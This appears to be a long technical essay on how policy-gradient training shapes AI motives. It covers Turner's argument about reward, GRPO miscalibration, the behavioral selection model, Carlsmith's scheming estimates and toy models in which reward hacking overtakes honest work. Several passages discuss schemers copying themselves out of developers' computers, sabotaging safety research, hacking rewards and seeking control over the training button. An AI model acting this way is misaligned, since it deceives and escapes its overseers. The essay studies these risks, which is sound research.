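There must be a link between the change in the parameters and the property in question. For reply length, an experimenter can find this link by measuring replies before and after the update. For a motive such as desire for reward, somebody has to say which internal changes would count as strengthening it. Turner describes such changes in English phrases like "be more likely to eat pizza in similar situations". He admits that he isn't certain that gradients fit such concepts, but he still thinks this is a better way to reason than assuming that reward is what the agent maximizes. That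 seems fair as a comparison, but the link remains a guess until someone measures it.

### Updates that don't follow the gradient

Finally, the update must follow the gradient, and in practice it usually doesn't do so exactly. Most developers of large networks use adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which divides each slope by the typical size of recent slopes for the same parameter. This can reverse a marginal claim. Suppose the slopes of J are steady at 1 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, and a property x falls by 1 per unit of the first parameter and rises by 2 per unit of the second. A step along the gradient raises J and changes x in proportion to −1 + 0.02, so x falls. Adam also raises J, but it moves both parameters by about the same amount, so x changes in proportion to −1 + 2 and rises.

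Weight decay, another common addition, shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update, whatever the reward. Habits that depend on parameters with almost no slope will slowly fade, even if nothing in training penalises them. Clipping can mean shortening any update that is too long, which doesn't change its direction. In PPO, clipping instead removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction since the model produced the batch. This biases the update, although it made no noticeable difference in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

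A different modification did matter in those experiments. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers, as a baseline does, but then also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The experiments trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, rewarding each prediction with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best policy for this reward is to report the true probability.

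Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model gives two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 prediction gets a slightly higher reward if the outcome is yes and a much lower one if it is no, so 0.7 has the higher average reward. But with only two predictions, dividing by the spread of the rewards always gives +1 to the better one and −1 to the worse, however large the difference was. The 0.9 prediction scores higher 70% of the time, so its average score is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the update makes overconfidence more likely.

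In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, each with its own true probability, GRPO drove the predictions to the most extreme values the model could give, 0.01 or 0.99. PPO, RLOO (a third method), and GRPO without the division produced well-calibrated predictions. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real data about whether switching off a gene has a strong effect on cells. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other three methods. Someone who looked only at the reward would have predicted calibration from all four.

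Examining the first update would not have revealed the bias, because when the model's predictions are spread evenly over the possible values, the normalised and unnormalised methods score them almost identically. The bias appears as the predictions start to cluster, and as they become more overconfident, the next updates become more biased.

### How far one update reaches

The gradient is only the "local direction of steepest ascent", according to *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of a Harvard textbook. OpenAI's tutorial warns of a practical consequence. Programmers usually compute a policy gradient by writing a loss whose gradient matches it for a batch that the current policy has just produced. After one step the two no longer match, and the loss has "no more connection to performance". If the programmer keeps lowering the loss on the same batch, performance usually collapses. Methods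 like PPO do reuse each batch for several updates, but they use clipping to keep the policy close to the one that produced the data. Bereket and Leskovec made eight updates per batch in their gene experiment.

The formula in Turner's essay therefore supports only a claim about the next update to a given agent. His prediction about what a trained agent will finally value covers thousands or millions of updates, most of them to later versions of the agent that do not yet exist. Turner expects the agent to settle on something that accompanied reward in the past, such as putting trash away, before it could settle on reward itself. The early value has to last through the later updates if early strengthening of trash-collecting is to produce a finished agent that still cares about trash.

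One way it could last is if later updates don't change it. The small, constant gaps that Finnveden describes make this less plausible, but the outcome still depends on the length of the run. In the toy calculation in the previous section, with a reward gap of 0.01 and a starting probability of 1%, the probability of choosing by predicted reward reaches only 1.1% after 10,000 updates, but is above 99% after a million. The marginal claim that each update slightly favours reward-seeking is true throughout, so we can't infer from it which value the finished agent has unless we know how long training lasts.

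The other way is for the agent to protect the value itself, by leaving the button alone for the same reason that Turner's raspberry-seeking agent might avoid the blueberry. One commenter turned this into a story, which Turner edited and approved. In it, training for human approval first strengthens a model's honest and considerate behaviour. Once the model can see that tricking people would also be rewarded, it avoids anything close to trickery so that training never strengthens the habit.

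Daniel Filan doubted this story. He thought training in a complicated environment should also reinforce trying new things in case they turn out well, which would push the model toward whatever earns the most reward in situations it knows how to reach. Turner replied that the habit might become more selective, so that the model would learn to try new things unless they would obviously change its values for the worse. He compared this to people who are curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime. Both are guesses about which habit a long series of updates would build. Turner's also requires that the agent can steer what it samples before the updates wear down its early values.

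Even if early values do protect themselves, people worried about losing control of the button may not be reassured. Pope remarked that an AI in this position would probably want control over the button anyway, to prevent updates it wouldn't endorse. He called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

### How much follows for developers

Turner concluded that any reasoning based on reward optimization is "now suspect until otherwise supported", and advised people to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximize. Richard Ngo had earlier made a similar point about objectives shaping a system's motivations rather than defining them, but he thought Turner's position was much too strong and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed. In his view, improving the reward is one of the few good tools developers have for moving an agent toward the kind of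 thinking they want. For instance, if we reward agents for lying to us, we should expect them to be less honest.

Turner agreed about obvious cases like this one but doubted that developers could tell whether a more sophisticated reward would produce better thinking inside the agent. Ngo's example is itself a marginal claim, and it is well supported for behaviour, because the formula does make rewarded lies more likely. Its effect on the agent's honesty in general depends on the link that neither of them could measure. Ngo also suggested distinguishing the training algorithm's optimization target from that of the policy it produces, since "the agent's optimization target" could mean either. Under that distinction, the title of Turner's essay is about the policy and Christiano's argument about lower loss is about the algorithm, though Christiano goes on to draw conclusions about the policy.

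### Agents that plan

Turner's argument depends on reward reaching the agent only through updates. That isn't true of model-based agents, which predict the results of possible actions and choose among them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objected that such agents plan toward predicted reward, so reward plainly is their target. Turner agreed about agents that search through possible futures and rank them by the reward itself. Since September 2023, a note at the top of his essay has limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which train a policy directly from sampled actions and rewards without planning.

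They continued to disagree about AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that plays board games by searching ahead. Turner argued that its search mostly relies on a trained network's estimate of how good each position is, so the system may pursue something that went along with winning in the past. Gwern replied that a deeper search reaches more finished games, where the true result replaces the estimate, so the network's errors stop mattering. He is right about unlimited search, but with the amount of search a real program can do, the network's errors still affect which move it picks.

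Gwern also argued that model-free training can itself produce a planner. If the left of two levers gives a reward and the right one doesn't, a simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If someone then swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left until more training slowly undoes the habit. A network with a memory can be trained in the same way, with its history of rewards as input, while the levers occasionally swap. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, gets no reward and changes to the other one. It does this with its parameters frozen, without any update.

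The same formula updates both networks, and each update makes better-than-average actions more likely. The second network learns to adjust its behaviour to get reward because it can see its past rewards and, in its training, using them earns more reward. Turner's description of the updates can therefore be correct while the trained policy still pursues reward. Whether the policy does so depends on what the network can observe and how varied its training is. This doesn't show that the second network would prefer reward to completing a task, since pulling the right lever is its only task.

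## The case for combining selection with the starting point

Reasoning from the optimum often leaves open which motive a trained system will have, because several motives can earn the maximum reward. Reasoning from each update requires a description of the current system, which keeps changing during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines these approaches by predicting a system's motives from how strongly training favours the behaviour each motive produces and how likely each motive was to begin with.

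Mallen and Shlegeris say this mostly repackages existing ideas. Some researchers expect advanced systems to pursue reward. Others, including Turner, expect a collection of habits, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each group justifies its prediction by arguing that a system with that motive would do well in reinforcement learning.

### How a motive gains influence

The model's basic unit is a cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside the network that affects what the system does. Turner's rule for grabbing trash and a motive are both examples. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would substantially change the probabilities of the system's actions in many situations. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

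Mallen and Shlegeris use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to work out which patterns training selects. In the graph for their coding agent, the agent's actions affect the reward through the test results and the reward model's score, and the reward affects how much influence each pattern has in the system that developers release. The last arrow represents the updates, which strengthen the patterns that favoured rewarded actions. To judge whether training would select a pattern, we ask which actions it would lead to and follow the arrows from those actions to the pattern's influence.

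Where a motive's goal sits in the graph is often enough to predict whether training will strengthen the motive. Suppose a system wants the reward recorded in its log files to be high. If it can raise the recorded reward only by passing more tests, the reward used in training rises too, and the motive gains influence. If it can edit the log files directly, the recorded reward rises but the reward used in training does not, and the motive gains no influence. The same motive can therefore do well in a weak system and badly in a more capable one, so a ranking of motives from early in training may not hold later.

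The claim that reward leads to influence is a claim about what each update does, and it isn't exactly true. In the blue wall calculation, one update strengthened two features that had no effect on the robot's decision to grab. Accidental gains like these tend to reverse when training covers varied situations, so the claim is more reliable for the average of many updates than for any single one.

### Motives that score equally well

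The three kinds of motive that tied in the coding example differ in where their goals are in the graph. A reward-seeker is a type of fitness-seeker, meaning a system that wants influence itself or something that leads directly to it. A schemer wants something that influence leads to, such as having as many paperclips as possible in the long run. The third kind is a mixture of narrow drives aimed at earlier steps, such as passing tests. It ties with the other two only if it combines the drives in the proportions that produce the highest reward.

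Some of these narrow drives may operate only in certain situations. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, created by Anthropic researchers, that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. They also give a reason to doubt that such mixtures of drives will last. When a system meets a new kind of task, it may have no suitable drive yet but still be able to work out what would earn reward. Updates on that task then favour a general motive like reward-seeking. This pressure disappears if developers use only a few reward functions, because one drive for each would be enough.

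The motive that developers intend, such as following instructions, usually falls short of the maximum, because disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more reward.

The claim that the three kinds tie is an endpoint claim, and it depends on what the graph includes. A schemer might do worse than the basic graph suggests, since it has reason to do some things that risk its influence, such as copying itself out of the developers' computers or deliberately doing poor safety research. Developers also test systems before release. Once the graph includes these tests, a strict reward-seeker is no longer optimal, because it would accept an offer of high reward for doing something harmful, while a competent schemer would decline it. The set of optimal motives can therefore change even if the reward function stays the same.

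In a May 2026 follow-up, Mallen wrote that all the optimal patterns produce the same behaviour during training, and added in a footnote that this assumes a unique optimum. If two behaviours earn the maximum, like the short and long correct replies in the earlier example, two optimal motives could lead to different behaviour, and developers could tell the motives apart within the training distribution.

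### Priors and the posterior

Since reward doesn't decide between tied motives, something else has to. Mallen and Shlegeris call everything else that affects the outcome an implicit prior, and the priors they list favour different motives:

- Pretraining favours the habits that the model picked up from text.
- Simplicity may favour reward-seeking or scheming, because a single general motive might take fewer parameters than many narrow ones.
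- Speed may favour narrow drives, which require less reasoning before each action.
- Developers can make the intended motive more likely by describing it clearly in the text they train on.

They don't say how much weight each one deserves, so the list alone doesn't yield a prediction.

They compare the combined effect of priors and selection to Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by a factor for how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior. They advise treating a system's motives as "sampled from the posterior" and not assuming that the system will end up with the motive that has the largest factor.

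The following numbers are made up to show the difference. The factor represents how strongly training favours a motive, and the last column applies it three times.

| Motive | Factor | Before training | After some selection | After three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task as intended | 1 | 60% | 25% | 1% |
| Imperfect mixture of narrow drives | 4 | 36% | 59% | 36% |
| Reward-seeking | 10 | 3% | 12% | 47% |
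| Scheming | 10 | 1% | 4% | 16% |

Someone who picked the best-scoring motives would predict reward-seeking or scheming, but after some selection their combined probability is only 16%. They become the likelier outcome only if selection continues. Reward-seeking stays three times as likely as scheming throughout, because selection multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Actual training may not preserve that ratio. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that when a simplified policy gradient adjusts a mixture of fixed policies, the likelier of two equally rewarded policies becomes even more likely relative to the other.

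Mallen and Shlegeris think today's language models support their advice. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without some forms of reward hacking that training would have rewarded, because they never tried them. The two writers expect pretraining to have less effect as developers do more reinforcement learning, though other priors may persist. For example, a schemer that only needs to get reward during training may lose its unused machinery for deciding when to stop pursuing reward, and become a reward-seeker.

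*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes a small simulation in which the starting point affects the model's behaviour only for a while. An honest attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack always earns 1. If honest attempts and hacks start out equally likely, training ends in hacking. If hacks start out rare enough, the model first learns to make honest attempts, and a short run would end there, but with enough further updates the model moves to hacking. When each update uses only a few samples, some runs in which hacks start out rare still find the hack early and settle on it. Geodesic offers these results as an aid to intuition and says that they don't prove that language models behave the same way.

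### When the order of updates matters

Training may depend on the order of events, unlike Bayesian inference, which gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in. In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris's post, a system tries a reward hack early in training, gets caught and penalised a few times, and never tries it again. A subtler version would have earned more reward than honest work, but no update ever reinforces it. If the system had discovered the subtler version first, it could have become a reward hacker.

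They consider this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible, and admit that if it is strong, their model "isn't going to be very helpful". Their graph shows one typical episode of training, and they assume the same picture applies throughout. Under strong path dependence, each update depends on the patterns that earlier updates left behind, so a single graph can't represent the whole run. We could reapply the model at each stage, treating the current system's motives as the new prior. But then we would have to measure those motives repeatedly during training, and the forecast would become a series of marginal claims.

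A commenter who had reviewed a draft of the post objected that the first systems dangerous enough to escape human control will probably be far from optimal, so it would be more useful to study the prior than to work out which motives are optimal. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect dangerous systems to fall short of the highest reward, so the disagreement is about how far short they will fall. In the table, the prior largely determines the result after some selection, but matters much less after three times as much selection. To know which column applies to a real system, we would have to compare the strength of selection with how unlikely the motive was at the start, and nobody in the discussion had figures for either.

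The same commenter pointed out that developers also shape motives directly, for instance by training a model on documents that describe its character. He doubted that this counts as a prior, since developers can do it during or after reinforcement learning. The reply was that a causal graph can include selection processes other than reward. That keeps the framework general, but a forecast based only on rewards and pretraining could miss a late, deliberate change by developers.

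In the May 2026 follow-up, Mallen named a larger omission that the commenter Oliver Habryka had pointed out. Advanced systems may reflect on their own motives and revise them, and Mallen wrote that this might be the dominant cause of the motives they end up with. He compared them with people, whose motives come in large part from culture as well as natural selection. He doesn't think current systems can sustain this process yet, because they tend to become incoherent over very long stretches of text. He still considers the model quite predictive in the short to medium term.

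### Final properties and the path to them

In *Scheming AIs*, a report from the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) asked when the path training takes matters. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation, and has gone through standard pretraining and reinforcement learning on varied, lengthy tasks. He divided the arguments for and against this outcome into two groups. Some compare the final properties of different kinds of model, as if training could choose among finished models. These are endpoint claims with added assumptions about priors. Others concern which kinds of model training could reach through small changes along its path, and these depend on marginal claims about many successive updates.

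One hypothesis he discusses is that training gives the same result as drawing random networks, from the distribution developers use to set the starting parameters, until one performs as well as a trained network. This would make the path irrelevant. Chris Mingard and colleagues suggested that gradient descent approximates this procedure in at least some settings. The procedure is a draw from a posterior, so their results give some support to the Bayesian analogy, although they don't concern the motives of language models. Evolution seems to work differently because it has to build organisms through workable intermediate stages, which may be why animals don't have wheels.

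More generally, Carlsmith also says the path doesn't matter if training favours one kind of model over another in a direct comparison, can always find a route to the favoured kind, and runs for long enough. Even if a schemer emerged first, training could turn it into a reward-seeker because reward-seekers need less reasoning. If simplicity mattered more, a reward-seeker could instead become a schemer.

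He guesses that the path does matter, and that this makes scheming more likely. In a direct comparison, he expects schemers to lose because they have to work out why they should pursue reward and watch for chances to stop pursuing it. He imagines a network that can take 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input. If a schemer spends ten of those steps deciding to pursue reward, it loses 0.1% of its computation. A schemer can have a simpler goal, but he estimates that this saves at most about 0.0001% of the parameters. He calls the calculation hazy, and notes that a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel or remember the conclusion. If the calculation is roughly right, a schemer is most likely to survive by arising early and then staying at a local optimum.

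Of the arguments from final properties, Carlsmith takes the counting argument most seriously. A reward-seeker must want reward in particular, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else over the long term. So among the models that do well in training, there may be many more possible schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith doubts that we can turn these numbers directly into probabilities. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't conclude that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for each alternative, 100 updates that each halved the remaining possibilities would cancel the advantage. A commenter on the behavioral selection post similarly argued that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on an account of which networks training tends to find. Carlsmith accepts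 a weaker version, in which the number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously but not a measure of its probability.

How much these small advantages matter depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the room training leaves for models that earn less reward than they could. With very little slack, a 0.1% disadvantage may be decisive. With a lot, it could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as when developers stop training. Less slack would not help to distinguish motives that earn the same reward, like wanting the goal and wanting red objects in Turner's example.

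### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns the combination of selection and starting point into equations. It defines a reward-seeker loosely as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, across many training environments, and acts on that reasoning. In each environment, the average reward is

p × R + (1 − p) × L

where p is the propensity, the probability that the model reasons about reward when it produces an answer. R is the average reward of the answers that involve such reasoning, and L is the average reward of the others. The skill gap is R − L. Both kinds of answer improve with practice, so R rises faster when p is high and L rises faster when p is low. A further quantity for each skill, its learnability, sets how quickly it improves with a given amount of practice.

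Under the model's assumptions, both kinds of answer can eventually earn perfect reward. Once both do, every value of p is optimal, so the final propensity depends on what happened earlier in training. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the other answers don't catch up too quickly. It can also win without an initial advantage if reward-seeking answers improve fast enough.

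The last quantity is transfer, or how much a change in one environment carries over to others. If reasoning about reward transfers well and ordinary skills don't, each added environment strengthens the push toward reward-seeking while the skill gap closes no faster. The post therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that more environments can offset a lower starting propensity for it.

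A simplified version shows why. Earlier, the gradient on the parameter controlling p was g × p × (1 − p), where g was the reward advantage. Suppose g starts at 0.3 and shrinks steadily to zero over 2,000 updates as the ordinary answers improve, and the step size is 0.1. In a single environment, a propensity of 1% rises only to 1.4% before the gap closes. Now suppose that each push toward reward-seeking carries over to every other environment at a tenth of its strength, that every update includes all the environments, and that ordinary skills don't transfer at all. These are the approximate numbers of environments needed for p to reach one half before the gap closes:

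| Starting propensity | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 330 |
| 0.01% | 3,300 |

When the starting propensity is low, a tenfold drop in it requires about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship, in which the two quantities form a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in starting skills and in how similar they were to one another.

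The prediction depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. If improvements in ordinary answers carried over just as well, the push and the speed at which the gap closes would grow by the same factor, so extra environments would not change the result. One commenter noted that arithmetic probably generalises well across environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The post's author agreed that this was probably true of most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope for. Varied training could therefore build general skills quickly enough to remove the advantage of thinking about reward.

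*Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of its other assumptions are also doubtful. It treats every answer as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at one kind of answer doesn't help with the other. In a coding task, a model that learned to fix a bug while thinking about its grade then couldn't use what it learned at other times. The paper suggests that a more realistic version would let ordinary skills improve the reward-seeking answers, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach. A commenter wanted the paper's model to account for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking takes, which could make it harder to reach if reward-seeking answers mostly rely on ordinary skills.

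The post doesn't measure these quantities in a real training run. It proposes fine-tuning a language model so that reasoning about reward gives it an advantage, and raising its starting propensity for such reasoning so that the experiment doesn't need an enormous amount of training. The model would then go through reinforcement learning on one environment at a time and on several together. Researchers could check whether reasoning about reward carries over to environments outside the training set better than ordinary skills do. The prediction about varied training depends most on the assumption that it does.

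## When the direction of each update settles the destination

In *Physics of RL*, a push toward reward-seeking changes the finished model only if it builds up enough before the skill gap closes. Any push can run out too soon in this way, or reverse partway through training. Two problems small enough to solve completely show how this happens.

### The same push from two starting points

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and scores best when 2a + b = 5. Its objective is

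J = −½ × (5 − 2a − b)²

The slope of J is 2e with respect to a and e with respect to b, where e is the shortfall, 5 − 2a − b. As long as 2a + b is below 5, every update raises a twice as much as it raises b. With a step size of 0.1, every update also halves the shortfall.

| Updates so far | a, from (0, 0) | b, from (0, 0) | a, from (0, 3) | b, from (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
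| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 3.39 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

In both runs, a gains on b at every update, but it ends well above b in one and far below it in the other. Both runs approach J = 0, the highest possible score, which every point on the line 2a + b = 5 achieves. On that line, a exceeds b only where a is above 5/3, so the objective doesn't determine whether a will exceed b in a trained model.

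Because a always moves twice as far as b, a − 2b never changes during a run. It stays at 0 in one run and −6 in the other, so each run ends at the optimum where a − 2b has that value. Over a run, a can gain on b by only a fifth of the initial shortfall. From (0, 3) that gain is 0.4, so a starts 3 behind b and ends 2.6 behind. A run that starts with a = 0 ends with a ahead only if b starts below 5/6.

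Where the run ends also depends on the algorithm. Adam would raise both parameters equally from (0, 0), and if it settled, it would be at an optimum where both are about 1.67.

### A push that reverses

A policy can also have only one optimum and spend most of its training moving away from it. Consider a policy with three possible responses to a task. Failing earns 0, honest work earns 0.8 on average, and hacking the reward earns 1. Geodesic simulated the same kind of case. Suppose the policy starts out failing 90% of the time, doing honest work 9.9% of the time and hacking 0.1% of the time, and that softmax turns one adjustable score per action into these probabilities.

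The slope for each score is the action's probability times its reward minus the average reward, which starts at 0.0802. For honest work this is 0.099 × 0.7198, or about 0.0713. For hacking it is 0.001 × 0.9198, or about 0.0009. The honest score rises about 77 times as fast as the hacking score, even though hacking earns more, because the policy does honest work 99 times as often.

Nothing about the starting point changes the optimum. The average reward is a weighted average of 0, 0.8 and 1, so it equals 1 only for a policy that always hacks. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the run goes approximately like this:

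| Updates so far | Failing | Honest work | Hacking | Honest answers per hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.10% | 99 |
| 10 | 39% | 61% | 0.17% | 370 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 99.2% | 0.03% | 3,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 99.9% | 0.009% | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.007% | 99.99% | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 74,000 | 0.001% | 99.997% | 0.002% | 51,000 |
| 285,000 | 0.02% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

To find the turning point, let F, H and K be the probabilities of failing, honest work and hacking. Substituting the average reward, 0.8H + K, into the slopes gives

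slope for the honest score = H × (0.8F − 0.2K)

slope for the hacking score = K × (F + 0.2H)

The honest score gains on the hacking score until their slopes are equal, which happens when F × (0.8H − K) = 0.4 × H × K. By that stage H is almost 1 and K is tiny, so F is about half of K. Honest work gains early on only because it is better than failing. As failures disappear, the average reward climbs to 0.8 and honest work stops being better than average, while hacking is still 0.2 better than average. But the policy hacks so rarely by then that this advantage produces almost no change. The slopes become equal after about 74,000 updates, and hacking takes about another 211,000 to become as common as honest work.

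After that long wait, hacking goes from 1% of answers to 99% in about 540 updates. The average reward rises to 0.79 within the first hundred updates, stays close to 0.8 for more than 280,000, and then jumps to 1. If hacks start out half as common, the wait is about four times as long.

A forecast based on the early updates would therefore be wrong about a run of 300,000 updates, and one based only on the optimum would be wrong about a run of 10,000. Geodesic's exact-gradient simulations show the same pattern. If you start with a run where honest work wins and then raise the number of updates, the trajectories "sharply veer off towards the hacking solution". Geodesic notes that in this model exact gradients always reach the highest-reward action eventually.

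Exact gradients give every action some weight, however rare, but real training uses only sampled answers. With 16 answers per update, the first 1,000 updates of the run above would include about three hacks among 16,000 answers. A run might sample a hack in the first few updates, when a single one can make a big difference, or it might sample none. This is why some of Geodesic's small-sample runs settled on hacking early.

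### When two answers earn the same

If honest work and hacking earned the same reward, the early lead would never reverse. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy gradient, and Geodesic gives a shorter proof. Take two actions that both earn the highest reward, and suppose that at least one other action earns less. Let A be the highest reward minus the average reward. The slope for the score of each top action is its probability times A. The gap between the two scores therefore changes at the rate

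(probability of the likelier action − probability of the rarer one) × A

A is positive because the policy always has some chance of choosing the worse action. The gap between the two actions' scores therefore grows as long as the likelier action stays likelier. That action can't lose its lead, because the gap would first have to shrink to zero. Under softmax, the ratio of the likelier action's probability to the other's depends only on this gap, so the ratio rises throughout training. The proof treats training as a continuous flow with exact gradients.

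The ratio also has no upper limit in this setting. If s is the exponential of an action's score, then 1/s falls at the same rate for both top actions, so the difference between their values of 1/s stays fixed. As the likelier action's score grows without limit, its 1/s goes to zero, so the other action's 1/s approaches that fixed difference and its score levels off. In the earlier example of three replies, the wrong one started at 60%, the short correct one at 30% and the long correct one at 10%. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the short reply reaches about 96% after 100 updates and 99% after 1,000, while the long one falls to about 3% and then 1%, even though both earn full reward throughout.

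Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. Its simulated model has three patterns of thinking. One usually fails the task, one does the task for the right reasons, and one does equally well in training but behaves badly elsewhere. Three runs started with different proportions of the two successful patterns, and those proportions alone decided which motive became dominant. The runs' success rates during training were indistinguishable, but only the run that started with more of the well-intentioned pattern behaved well outside training. Geodesic leaves open whether these effects depend on the softmax form it chose.

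Some evidence from real models points the same way. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, modelled GRPO as acting on groups of similar solutions. In their equations, the correct group that starts out largest stays largest and ends up with nearly all the probability, while the incorrect groups even out. They also trained two language models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, and used a separate network to sort the correct answers to each question into clusters. The average number of distinct correct clusters fell from 2.35 to 1.97 in the smaller model and from 3.36 to 1.45 in the larger one. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 38.7% to 46.7% in the smaller model and from 9.2% to 37.5% in the larger one.

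These averages show that correct answers became more alike, as the theory predicts, but not that the approach that came to dominate was the most common one at the start. Automatic clustering is also an imperfect way to decide whether two solutions use the same approach. But Rad and colleagues removed the effect by changing the update. They gave correct answers in rarer clusters a larger bonus, and the averages rose to 6.40 and 10.25 clusters. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was also two to three points higher than with ordinary GRPO.

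*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a single reinforcement learning update with a large enough step makes the model give all the correct answers to a question almost exactly equal probability. This differs from the winner-take-all result but doesn't contradict it, because the settings are different. Even in the softmax example, two answers that start with exactly equal probability stay equal under exact gradients. The theorem is a reason not to treat winner-take-all as a general property of reinforcement learning.

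### What makes the inference valid

We can now say what would justify going from "each update pushes toward X" to "training reaches X". Let x measure the property, and say that the model has X once x reaches some level c. Take a set of parameter settings that includes the starting point and that no update can leave. Suppose that from every setting in this set where x is below c, the next update raises x by at least some fixed amount δ greater than zero. Then training reaches X after at most

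(c − starting value of x) / δ

updates, rounded up to a whole number. The guarantee requires the push to exist everywhere training can go, and its size to stay above a fixed minimum until the model has X.

Each example above breaks one of these conditions. In the fit of 2a + b = 5, every update pushes toward a, but each push is half the size of the one before, so the total is too small. In the hacking example, the ratio of honest to hacking answers would have to keep rising until it reached the desired level, but it stops rising at about update 74,000. Someone looking at only the first thousand updates would not see this.

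A claim about where training ends also requires the model to keep X after reaching it. In the hacking example, the policy gives honest answers at least 99% of the time within a hundred updates and stays above that level for more than 280,000 more, but then loses the property. A guarantee about the endpoint therefore also requires that no update leads from a setting with X to one without it.

A minimum size for the push is sufficient but not necessary. With the two equally rewarded replies, the push on the ratio shrinks toward zero as the wrong reply becomes rare, but so slowly that the total is unlimited, and the short reply can get as close to 100% as we like. Suk and Duan's theorem uses a similar weaker condition, that the sum of the pushes must grow without limit.

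Theorists sometimes prove the stronger kind of claim for a whole region. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) does this in one step of its proof, which considers a stage of training at which the best action in a state is reliably worth more than any rival. If the best action is also at least as likely as a given rival, it gets at least as large an update, so it remains at least as likely afterwards. The same reasoning applies to every later update.

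The hacking example has a region like this. Whenever the policy hacks at least as often as it does honest work, the slope for hacking is larger, so hacking will always remain at least as frequent. In that region, we can infer from the direction of one update which behavior will dominate, but we can't do so for a policy that does honest work 99 times as often as it hacks. The formula and the rewards are the same in both cases, so whether the inference is valid depends on the current policy.

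This condition is difficult to check for a language model. We can write down the slopes for every possible policy when there are only three actions, but in a language model an experimenter can measure the push only at settings that training has visited and at any variations the experimenter creates. Results from several starting points would be better evidence than many measurements along one run, because they would show how the push changes across the region. They still wouldn't cover settings that only a much longer run would reach.

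### When updates lead away from the optimum first

The hacking example also shows that a true endpoint claim doesn't imply the corresponding marginal claim. The only optimum is pure hacking, yet for 74,000 updates hacking becomes less likely relative to honest work. Its absolute probability rises slightly at first, because failing becomes rarer, and then falls from 0.17% to 0.002%.

The same calculation applies if the best action is one we want. Suppose the action worth 0.8 is a partly correct solution and the action worth 1 is a complete one. The optimum is always to give the complete solution, as developers would want, but the updates first teach the model to give partly correct ones. If developers gave the partly correct solution no reward, the complete one would overtake the rest in fewer than 600 updates instead of about 285,000.

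*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a softmax policy with one best output, one mediocre output whose reward is above the initial average, and any number of bad outputs. If the best output is rare enough at the start compared with the mediocre one, its probability falls until the policy gives the mediocre output almost every time. If the best output starts with probability q, escaping from there takes at least on the order of q^(−14/13) units of training time. But if a faulty reward function scores the mediocre output as low as the worst ones, reaching the best output takes at most on the order of 1/q. The gap between the two times grows without limit as q shrinks. In the toy example above, the escape time grows even faster, roughly in proportion to 1/q².

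In simulations with rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest, the policy stalled on the mediocre output, as predicted. The theorem assumes that changing one output's score doesn't change the others. When outputs share parameters, the result depends on how similar they are. If the changes that favour the mediocre output work against the best one, the policy may never reach the best output. In that case the endpoint claim about the objective is still true, but the run doesn't reach that endpoint, even in the limit.

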